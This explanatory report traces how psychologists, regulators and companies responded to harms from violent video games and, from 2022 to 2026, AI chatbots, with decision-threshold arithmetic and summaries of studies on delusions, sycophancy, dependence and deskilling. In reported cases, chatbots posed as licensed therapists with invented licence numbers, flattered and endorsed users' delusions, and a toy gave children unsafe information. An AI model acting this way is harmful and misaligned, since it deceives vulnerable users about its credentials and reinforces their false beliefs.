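The American Psychological Association has published three versions of its position on violent video games. In the first, in August 2005, it said that exposure to violent media appeared to increase hostile feelings, aggressive thoughts and suspicion of other people's motives, according to Stetson University's *No Link Between Video Games, Violence* (2013). The association also called for less violence in games marketed to children, according to RetailWire's *20 Years of Data Shows Impact of Video Games on Kids* (2005).

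The association set up a task force in January 2013 to review newer research. Later that year a group of scholars, including the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, wrote an open letter asking the association to avoid policy statements that could mislead the public. The association still adopted a second resolution in August 2015. *American Psychological Association affirms link between violent games and aggression* (2015) describes the task force's report, which found a consistent relation between violent games and aggression but "insufficient evidence" about criminal violence. The association used the resolution to urge the industry to design games suited to players' ages and to ask for more informative ratings, according to its magazine, Monitor on Psychology (2015).

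Many people overlooked the distinction between aggression and crime. Journalists and politicians cited the resolution as evidence that games cause mass shootings, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*. In March 2020 the APA issued a third version, in which it stated that there was too little evidence for a causal link between games and violent behaviour and warned readers not to blame games for mass shootings. It still reported a "small, reliable association" with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, according to Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*.

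The American Psychological Association's 2020 statement on video game violence mainly changed the emphasis, making the limits of the evidence harder to miss. In 2015, the association had already called the evidence linking games to criminal violence insufficient, so Technology Liberation Front's *The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020) overstated the shift when it welcomed the statement as a slow change of course. The revision took four years and seven months, although it required no new research.

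The remaining claim about aggression is still disputed. Critics reanalysed the studies behind the 2015 report, and Ferguson said the evidence "was not sufficient" for its conclusions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression*. Ferguson also signed the 2013 letter and chaired a committee of the association's own media psychologists that dissented from the 2015 policy, so these three objections are not independent. On the other side, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) argues that the 2020 wording is reasonable but has also confused the public, and that researchers should reopen the question.

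The original warning had a drawback, even though it didn't ban anything. The association's president said in 2020 that blaming games draws attention away from better predictors of violence, such as a history of violent behaviour.

### When a doubtful warning justifies action

An institution can't wait to find out whether a warning was right before deciding what to do about it. A simple rule compares the cost of a precaution, *C*, with the loss it would avert if the harm is real, *L*. If the probability of harm is *p*, doing nothing leads to an average loss of *pL*, while acting costs *C* whether or not the harm is real. Acting is therefore better when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

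*p* > *C*/*L*.

Under this rule, waiting to be 95% sure makes sense only if the precaution costs almost as much as the harm.

The swine flu programme of 1976 shows how the rule works, using Hansen and Tickner's figures. A new strain similar to the deadly flu of 1918 had infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The previous pandemic, in 1968, had cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the threshold was 135/3,900, or about 3.5%. Experts then believed that new flu strains always led to major epidemics, so the programme looked like an easy choice.

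The calculation was too favourable. Only 40 million of 200 million Americans had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease that appeared more often in vaccinated people. Lawsuits raised the total cost to roughly $225 million. If vaccinating a fifth of the population would have prevented a fifth of the loss, or $780 million, the programme needed about a 29% chance of a pandemic to break even. That threshold was eight times the earlier one, though the evidence about flu had not changed. Whether the decision was unreasonable depends more on these estimates than on the fact that the pandemic never came.

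The same rule explains why an advisory needs less evidence than a ban. Suppose a popular product may be causing harm worth $1 billion. An advisory would cost $5 million and persuade enough people to avoid a tenth of the harm. A ban would prevent all the harm but deprive users of benefits worth $400 million.

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the harm is real | Better than doing nothing if the probability exceeds |
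|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | $5 million | $100 million | 5% |
| Ban | $400 million | $1 billion | 40% |

The ban costs $395 million more than the advisory and averts $900 million more in harm if the warning is correct, so it is better than the advisory only when the chance of a correct warning is above 44%. Between 5% and 44%, the advisory is the best choice.

Whether officials can reverse a ban also affects how likely the harm must be to justify acting early. Suppose that the harm averted and the benefits lost under a ban are spread evenly over ten years, and that a conclusive study will appear in two. If the harm is real, banning the product now rather than after the study averts $200 million in harm and costs $80 million in lost benefits, a net gain of $120 million. If the harm is not real, a ban that officials can lift after two years wastes $80 million, while a permanent one wastes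 $400 million. Acting before the study is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the harm is real exceeds 40% for the reversible ban, or 77% for the permanent one.

Of Venning's unconvincing reports, 37% proved correct. Under these invented thresholds, that rate would justify an advisory but not a ban. In practice, estimating *L* is the hardest part. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction come later and are harder to assign. Officials who count only what they can easily measure will therefore set the threshold too high.

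Professional bodies can set the threshold for warning too low if they assume that warnings do no harm. The broad vaping warnings of 2019 may have discouraged smokers from switching to e-cigarettes, and critics of the gaming disorder diagnosis feared that it would label normal behaviour as an illness. Frequent warnings also make people less likely to heed them. If an association issued an advisory every time the probability of harm was just above 5%, about 19 in 20 of those advisories would be false alarms, and parents might stop listening before a correct one came.

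## How professional bodies have responded to AI chatbots, 2022 to 2026

The American Psychological Association issued an advisory on social media 19 years after Facebook's launch. It moved faster on chatbots, issuing an advisory on their use for mental health three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By then, however, about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and the association had approached a regulator only after families sued a chatbot company over harm to their children.

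### From an editorial to a complaint

The earliest official statements were mainly about wrong medical information. In May 2023 WHO urged caution in using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in health care. A month later the American Medical Association's delegates voted for action to protect patients from false or misleading AI medical advice. Both bodies responded within seven months of ChatGPT's release, but bad medical advice was a familiar risk.

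News of psychological harm came from other sources. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks confiding in a chatbot on an app called Chai. That year the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, suspended its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave users weight loss tips, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025).

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, warned in August 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases then, but Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* recounts that he had tried ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky. Cases had emerged by July 2025, when he submitted a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025). Østergaard is now "quite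 certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but he calls his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until researchers have tested the idea.

The American Psychological Association wrote to the FTC after two lawsuits against Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with a character that falsely claimed to be a licensed therapist. In December, parents in Texas sued over two more children, including a 17-year-old boy with autism who had become violent towards his parents while confiding in a fictional psychologist. The Texas lawsuit was part of the basis for the association's letter, sent that month, according to Creative Collaboration's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025). The association asked the commission to investigate whether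 chatbot companies were deceiving the public, as Harrison Dupré reported in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*.

In February 2025, Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, argued before an FTC panel that the chatbots encouraged dangerous beliefs instead of challenging them, and that a human therapist who gave the same answers could lose their licence. However, in an experiment that The Salt Lake Tribune also describes, 830 people compared replies to fictional couples in therapy and rated ChatGPT's higher overall than those of human clinicians. But they were judging single replies to invented problems, while the boys in the lawsuits had used chatbots for long periods.

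| Date | Event | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Belgian newspaper reports a suicide linked with a chatbot | 4 months |
| May 2023 | WHO calls for caution with language models in health care | 6 months |
| August 2023 | Østergaard warns about delusions | 9 months |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | 1 year 11 months |
| December 2024 | Psychologists' association writes to the FTC | 2 years 1 month |
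| June 2025 | Psychologists' advisory on AI and adolescents | 2 years 7 months |
| September 2025 | FTC begins a study; psychologists testify to the Senate | 2 years 10 months |
| November 2025 | Psychologists' advisory on chatbots and mental health | 3 years |
| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy | 3 years 11 months |

### What the psychologists advised

In June 2025, the association issued its first advisory on AI, which was about adolescents. The association asked developers to protect young users from manipulation and from losing real friendships to simulated ones.

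The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) is the closest equivalent to the 2023 advisory on social media. Its main recommendation is not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment. The association accepts that some apps built for mental health may reduce stress or loneliness, but notes that the supporting studies did not cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. It found that these chatbots had little or no evidence behind them and little or no monitoring after release.

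Much of the advisory deals with product design. Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy, whereas therapists learn when to challenge a patient. The association asked developers to prompt users to take breaks and to limit how much a chatbot remembers, so that users are less likely to feel they are in a continuous relationship. It also wanted a law against chatbots posing as licensed professionals. These recommendations were more specific than its 2023 advice on social media, which focused on adult supervision.

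The association also pointed to a gap in the FDA's powers. A company can avoid having its chatbot regulated as a medical device by making no medical claims for it, even if millions of people use it for emotional support. A similar gap had applied to e-cigarettes in 2010.

### Testimony on toys

Mitchell Prinstein, the association's chief of psychology, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025, at a hearing where Garcia and other parents also spoke. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), he argued that decades of research on child development already showed what the dangers were, so "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act". He told senators that the country must not repeat its mistakes with social media. He also disclosed that several of the papers he cited were preprints or reported preliminary data.

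Prinstein gave unusual attention to toys with chatbots inside them, which companies were developing for children as young as infants. Experts at a meeting organised by Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital had identified four neglected concerns:

- Toddlers might form attachments to a toy that interfere with their attachment to parents.
- The toys do not teach in the gradual way that suits young children.
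- They may repeat biases or unsuitable material from the internet, and few makers have planned for a child who tells a toy about abuse.
- Young children can't judge whether what the toy tells them is true.

The evidence for these concerns was indirect. Earlier experiments had found that a talking doll could influence children's moral judgements, and that five-year-olds cared about their reputation with a robot. No study had followed children who grew up with chatbot toys, because the toys were too new. Prinstein also made the use of chatbot toys sound more common than his figures showed. He said that almost half of young children relied on AI daily, but that figure refers to voice assistants, which include household devices that are not toys.

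Even so, this warning came earlier in its product's spread than any other in the chatbot record. Two months later the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests in which a teddy bear called Kumma discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find knives and matches. Its maker temporarily stopped selling it, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. A consumer group could show this fault in an afternoon with a single bear, without finding an injured child, but any effects on attachment will take years to measure.

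### Regulators and a bankruptcy

In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) also filed a complaint about unlicensed "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. It sent the complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states. Some of the characters had given invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality.

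On September 11, 2025, nine months after the psychologists' letter, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children and what they did about it. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders began a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, which was less than the psychologists had asked for. The FTC often takes years to publish such studies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and Lennett noted in *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that it had set no date for this one.

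California moved faster. Its legislature passed a bill on companion chatbots in September 2025, and the governor signed it in October. The law requires safeguards and lets families sue. The FTC eventually subpoenaed two leading developers in October 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). But the subpoenas concern safety incidents and possible breaches of consumer law more broadly, so they are not a direct response to the complaint about fake therapists.

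The heaviest consequence for any company came in the same month, when Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs along with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Running such a service is expensive, so the company might have gone bankrupt even without the lawsuits. A buyer could still keep the product on the market, so forty attorneys general asked the court to protect children and users' private conversations in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

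### Psychiatrists, paediatricians and the question of a diagnosis

Psychiatrists have mostly responded through journals. *Psychiatric News*, the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper, published a special report on "AI-induced psychosis" in October 2025. In March 2026, its article "ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations" reported researchers' advice that clinicians should routinely ask patients about chatbots. The newspaper states that its contents don't necessarily reflect the association's views, so neither article counts as an action by the association.

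In January 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics published a new policy on children's digital surroundings as a whole, not chatbots in particular. That month, the National Academy of Medicine, which advises the US government, held a public discussion and later published *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, with suggestions for using chatbots sensibly.

Neither the DSM nor the ICD contains a disorder of chatbot use, and most of the names in use are only labels. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* uses its title phrase "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label" and proposes no new syndrome. One case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, mentions the alternative name "AI-associated delusional disorder". The psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors have instead proposed sorting cases by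 the chatbot's role, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

Waiting to add a new diagnosis is easier to defend for chatbot-related delusions than it was for gaming, because someone with these delusions can already be diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and treated, whatever set the delusions off. But no diagnostic code records a chatbot's involvement, so researchers have to search doctors' notes for words such as "ChatGPT" to count these cases. Dependence on chatbots is more like gaming, since a person who can't stop talking to one may not fit any existing diagnosis.

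### Computing the delays

The action delay depends on what counts as the first published report. The Belgian story was the first widely known account of a death, but it was a newspaper report about a less popular app. Østergaard's editorial was a prediction, and the first lawsuit was a set of allegations. The table gives the delay in months from each.

| Starting point | To the letter to the FTC | To the advisory on adolescents | To the advisory on mental health |
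|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian report, March 2023 | 21 | 27 | 32 |
| Østergaard's editorial, August 2023 | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | 2 | 8 | 13 |

The Belgian report fits the definition best because it was published and described a harm. If we use it, the detection delay is four months and the action delay to the first advisory is two years and three months. The comparable action delay for social media was about 12 years.

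For delusions alone, the clinical literature did not come before the official warning. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. It was published in the last quarter of 2025, when the psychologists' association was already naming delusional thinking among the dangers. As with the vaping lung injury, the action delay would be close to zero if measured from publication in the medical journals.

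Professional bodies responded faster to chatbots than to social media whichever products the count starts from, but the often-quoted contrast of three years with 19 makes the difference look largest. The three years run from ChatGPT's release to the November 2025 advisory. Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion, had been available since 2017, and counting from then gives eight years, which is still less than half the 19 for social media. The 19 years are counted from Facebook's launch, and counting from Instagram's instead gives twelve and a half.

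### Eight hundred million users

OpenAI's own figures for weekly users show how quickly the audience grew while the institutions deliberated.

| Act | ChatGPT's weekly users at about that time |
|---|---|
| Letter to the FTC, December 2024 | 300 million |
| Advisory on adolescents, June 2025 | 500 to 700 million |
| Advisory on mental health, November 2025 | 800 million |
| Psychologists' survey, April 2026 | 900 million |

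Between the letter and the November advisory, ChatGPT gained about 500 million weekly users, or about 45 million a month. Facebook had about 3 billion monthly users when the American advisories on social media came out in 2023. Professional bodies responded to chatbots more than six times as fast as they had to social media, but the number of people exposed was only about four times smaller. The comparison is rough because it sets weekly users against monthly users and leaves out other chatbots.

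Institutions had a slightly better start with generative AI than with social media, because some American teenagers had not yet formed the habit of using AI. Prinstein told the Senate that over half of teenagers older than 13 used generative AI, whereas the Surgeon General's May 2023 advisory said that up to 95% of those aged 13 to 17 used social media.

Many of the 800 million users had also not been using ChatGPT for long. If its harms build up over a year or more, at most about 300 million of them had used it that long when the November advisory appeared. In that case, the advisory came earlier than the 800 million figure suggests, and much of the harm had yet to appear.

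### Two studies of delusions

The first large collection of cases came from people who believed a chatbot had hurt them or someone close to them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. The people affected wrote 95, and relatives, partners or friends wrote the other 90. Two clinicians read each account and decided whether it described delusions.

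Delusions appeared in 102 of the 185 accounts, or 55%. In nearly half of those, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, and grandiose beliefs were more frequent than persecutory ones, as one might expect from a product that flatters its users. More than half of all accounts mentioned social isolation, and about one in six mentioned losing a job. Four relatives or friends described a suicide.

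The accounts are weak evidence that chatbots caused the harms, and they don't show how common such harms are. Everyone who filled in the form already blamed a chatbot, and nobody checked their stories or diagnoses. The clinicians agreed only moderately on who was delusional. Reported harms clustered in mid-2025, soon after OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic update and let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. But more people were using chatbots by then, and only 86 accounts gave a usable date. Morrin and a co-author have research funding from OpenAI for other work, and another co-author runs the support group.

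Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee started from the opposite end, with everyone who had received mental health care there. They searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and three raters read the notes of patients with psychosis. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes 73 patients in three groups:

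- 28 had psychosis that the raters linked with using a chatbot.
- 17 had used a chatbot without any apparent effect on their illness.
- 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot.

The first group comprised 28 of the 215,712 patients seen between December 2022 and April 2026, or about one in 7,700, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Of these, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The raters thought the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases, but it rarely seemed to have started them.

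People having a first episode can already have symptoms, because psychosis usually develops gradually before it is diagnosed. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people at this stage are drawn to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If so, some of the association exists because the illness leads people to use chatbots.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. That period covers 23 of the study's 40 months, so a steady rate would have produced about 16 cases. The excess suggests GPT-4o may have contributed, but ChatGPT's audience also grew several times over in those years, and doctors who had read about AI psychosis were more likely to ask about chatbots and write down the answer. The study covered only one medical centre and used a rating system that nobody has validated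 clinically. It would have missed any patient whose doctor never mentioned AI, and anyone who never sought care.

### Why 55% and 0.013% can both be right

The support group's figure is the share of people reporting harm who had delusions, while Vanderbilt's is the share of all mental health patients who had chatbot-linked psychosis, so both can be true. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, 1,000 develop delusions linked to it, and 820 others suffer a different harm. If one in ten of those harmed writes to a support group, it receives 100 accounts of delusions and 82 of other harms. Delusions then make up 55% of its accounts but affect only 0.01% of users.

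Vanderbilt's rate also helps explain why Torous didn't see the wave of patients he expected at his Boston hospital. He told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected one after reading about AI psychosis in the news. At one case per 7,700 patients, a clinic with 5,000 patients would expect fewer than one case in more than three years. A harm that rare could still affect a very large number of people worldwide. But multiplying Vanderbilt's rate by 900 million users wouldn't give a valid estimate, because psychiatric patients are at higher risk than most people and many of them don't use chatbots.

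A Danish study gives some support to the American one. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University, where Østergaard works, searched the records of about 54,000 patients and concluded that chatbots were reinforcing delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*. These record reviews are clearly better evidence than the earlier research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented users.

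### What psychologists and OpenAI counted

For an April 2026 survey, the American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 licensed psychologists and received 1,242 responses, a completion rate of 6.3%. More than three-quarters of respondents had patients who talked about AI in therapy, and 39% had discussed a diagnosis that a patient had made using AI, according to the association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*.

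Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% saw some patients becoming dependent and 15% saw distorted thinking or delusions. A slightly larger share, 41%, had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping. Few psychologists responded, and those who worry about AI were probably more likely to do so, which could have skewed the results a great deal.

The 15% is a share of psychologists, not of patients. If each psychologist had 50 patients, distorted thinking in about one patient in 300 would be enough to produce that figure. That rate is still about 25 times Vanderbilt's, but "distorted thinking" is much broader than psychosis, and these psychologists all had patients who talked regularly with chatbots.

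In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to these problems, because psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common before chatbots existed and any service that large will have many users in distress. Clinicians don't see these conversations, and to find out whether ChatGPT makes users' symptoms worse, researchers would need to follow the same people over time using records that only OpenAI has.

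Outsiders can't check how OpenAI made its estimates, but the estimates are still the most useful that any institution in these cases has had so early. OpenAI published them voluntarily within three years of ChatGPT's launch, whereas Meta's research on teenage girls reached the public through a leak about 11 years after Instagram's launch.

### What companies changed after incidents

Companies changed their products faster than any professional body issued advice, usually after bad publicity or a lawsuit. By early 2025 Character.AI had added a reminder to every chat that its characters were not real people, a stronger notice for characters called "therapist" or "doctor", and a pop-up with a helpline number when users mentioned suicide. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the families, objected that a disclaimer can't break the illusion when the conversation keeps contradicting it. In November 2025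 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic ChatGPT update within days in April 2025, after users complained. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release but only a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. In October, OpenAI said it had retrained its model with help from more than 170 clinicians and had greatly reduced unsuitable replies to people in distress.

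Independent tests are a better guide than such announcements. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in March 2026, Shen and colleagues gave ChatGPT both psychotic and ordinary messages, and clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version of ChatGPT had written them. Based on the results, Shen and colleagues called for stronger oversight. But a test of single messages may miss the worst problems. Morrin and colleagues suspect that safeguards weaken over long conversations, and the people in their sample had typically used a chatbot for a year.

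### Lessons from social media, or another reaction to deaths

Some evidence suggests that institutions had learned from their experience with social media. Prinstein cited that history to the Senate as a reason to act on AI before long-term studies were finished. The psychologists' association issued two advisories on AI before anyone had published a large clinical study, asked for changes to specific features, and warned about AI toys when few children had them. By contrast, it took almost five years to issue an advisory on social media after receiving a detailed complaint about persuasive design in 2018.

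The dates mostly support the less flattering account. In 2023 a psychiatrist, Østergaard, published a specific warning and a newspaper reported a death, but the association did not approach the FTC that year. It approached the FTC within two months of Garcia's lawsuit and drew its main examples from court papers. The FTC issued its orders 16 days after the Raine family sued. Evans also attributed the association's action to chatbots having become realistic enough to fool people, but they were already realistic enough to worry Østergaard in 2023.

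Professional bodies seem to have reacted faster than before once a scandal broke. They may have learned from earlier cases. The evidence was also unusually easy to understand, because a chatbot leaves a transcript. Parents could show a court exactly what it had told their son, whereas nobody can tell from a teenager's scrolling history how it affected her mood.

The profession also had its own interest in acting against the chatbots. The 2018 complaint asked the psychologists' association to criticise its members' work for technology companies. The chatbots in 2024 were unlicensed competitors using the title "psychologist", which the association has always had reason to defend. Its concern for patients may be sincere and the evidence sound, but this was about the easiest case it could have faced, because someone had died, the chatbots' words were on record, and the culprit was outside the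 profession. The association would have none of those advantages with a harm that sends no patients to a clinic and no families to court.

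## How soon subtle harms from advanced AI would be noticed

Researchers have begun to study four effects of AI that would rarely lead anyone to a clinic or a court: flattery that weakens judgement, emotional dependence, loss of professional skills, and habitual reliance on chatbots to make decisions. They have found short-term effects, most of them small, but no proof of lasting damage to the public. If such damage exists but is small for each person, ordinary studies could miss it for many years, even if it affects hundreds of thousands of people.

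### Flattery that users prefer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026) tested 11 language models on requests for advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

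The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked with the approving version were about one point more convinced that they were right, on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In another experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly weaken the effect.

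One conversation can therefore change what people think and intend immediately afterwards. Nobody checked whether the participants later apologised, or whether a year of flattery damages friendships. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving version making people more apologetic than usual.

A harm like this produces few complaints. Participants rated the flattering replies higher and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for more advice. The person who loses most may be the other party to the quarrel, who never gets an apology and doesn't know a chatbot was involved.

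### Attachment without proof of addiction

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of emotional dependence on chatbots. The team altered Llama 3.1, an openly available model, so that they could set its manner anywhere from cold and formal to warm, humorous and apparently interested in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings, and each person talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

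Over the month, people who used the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points on a 100-point scale) and became more interested in AI companionship. They enjoyed these versions more at first, but most of that difference had disappeared by the twentieth session. Friendliness had no detectable effect on measures of depression, anxiety or loneliness.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. But about 25% would have fitted that description if both feelings had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between versions is more informative, with one extra person showing the pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one.

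Other trials had mixed results on loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain changes in the whole sample.

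Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Their general well-being did not change. The result needs repeating because the researchers had designed the trial to detect larger effects, of 0.3 standard deviations. Dropout also differed between the groups, at 26% in the one-day group and 14% in the two-week group. All participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

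The fear that AI companions are addictive has not been confirmed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness and was less habit-forming than word games. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies also did not show true attachment or a distinct addiction.

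### Lost skills and delegated decisions

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared 1,443 examinations, all done without AI, from before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

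The study was observational and had no comparison clinics without AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It is unknown whether other professions are losing skills in the same way. Patients cannot tell when their doctor misses an adenoma, so this harm is hard to notice without statistics.

Evidence on delegated decisions comes mainly from one company's records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain were both at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe examples of each made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, users asked for the exact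 wording of romantic messages, sent them and came straight back for the next one.

A conversation with this potential doesn't necessarily harm anyone. Signs that users had acted against their values, such as regret over a message that "wasn't me", appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have 18,000 like this. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

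Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations on which users had left feedback, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why. The models may have changed, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reports that most other research on delegation measures what people intend to do or say they do, rather than how they make important decisions. Questionnaires designed for other habits may not help much. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' dependence on AI, questions about lost sleep, damaged relationships and difficulty controlling use did not distinguish dependent participants from the rest. The typical answer in both groups was 1 on a four-point scale.

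| Harm | Shown so far | Still feared |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | One conversation makes people surer they are right and less willing to make amends | Lasting damage to judgement and relationships |
| Emotional dependence | Friendly chatbots increase attachment within four weeks; loneliness fell slightly in one trial of giving up AI | Addiction, or worse mental health across the population |
| Loss of skill | Doctors at four clinics found fewer adenomas without AI after it arrived | AI as the proven cause, and similar losses in other professions |
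| Handing over decisions | A small share of users express regret at having followed a chatbot | A general decline in people's ability to decide for themselves |

### When five cases are enough

Suppose a hospital normally sees one case of a rare illness a year, which is an average of *m* = 1/12 of a case a month. If cases occur independently, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* cases in one month:

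*P*(*k*) = *e*⁻ᵐ*m*ᵏ/*k*!

For five cases, this comes to 0.92 × 0.000004/120, or about 3 in 100 million. Including the chance of six or more barely changes the answer. Doctors who see five such patients on their ward in a month can be almost certain that something has changed, even without a control group, as the doctors in Wisconsin were in 2019.

The calculation is less decisive for someone searching many hospitals at once. If 6,000 hospitals each track 1,000 illnesses this rare, they make 72 million monthly comparisons a year, and about two will show five cases by chance. Doctors still have to ask what the patients have in common.

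### Why 500,000 extra cases could go unseen

Depression is so common that a few extra cases reveal nothing. Suppose a product raises the share of people who become depressed in a year from 10% to 10.5%. Among 100 million users, that is 500,000 extra cases. To detect the difference, researchers need the following number of people in each of two groups, one using the product and one not:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

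The two rates of depression are *p*₁ and *p*₂. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 gives at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does exist. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.184/0.000025, or about 58,000 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample. A rise from 10% to 10.25% would take almost 230,000 people per group to detect, though it would still mean 250,000 extra cases.

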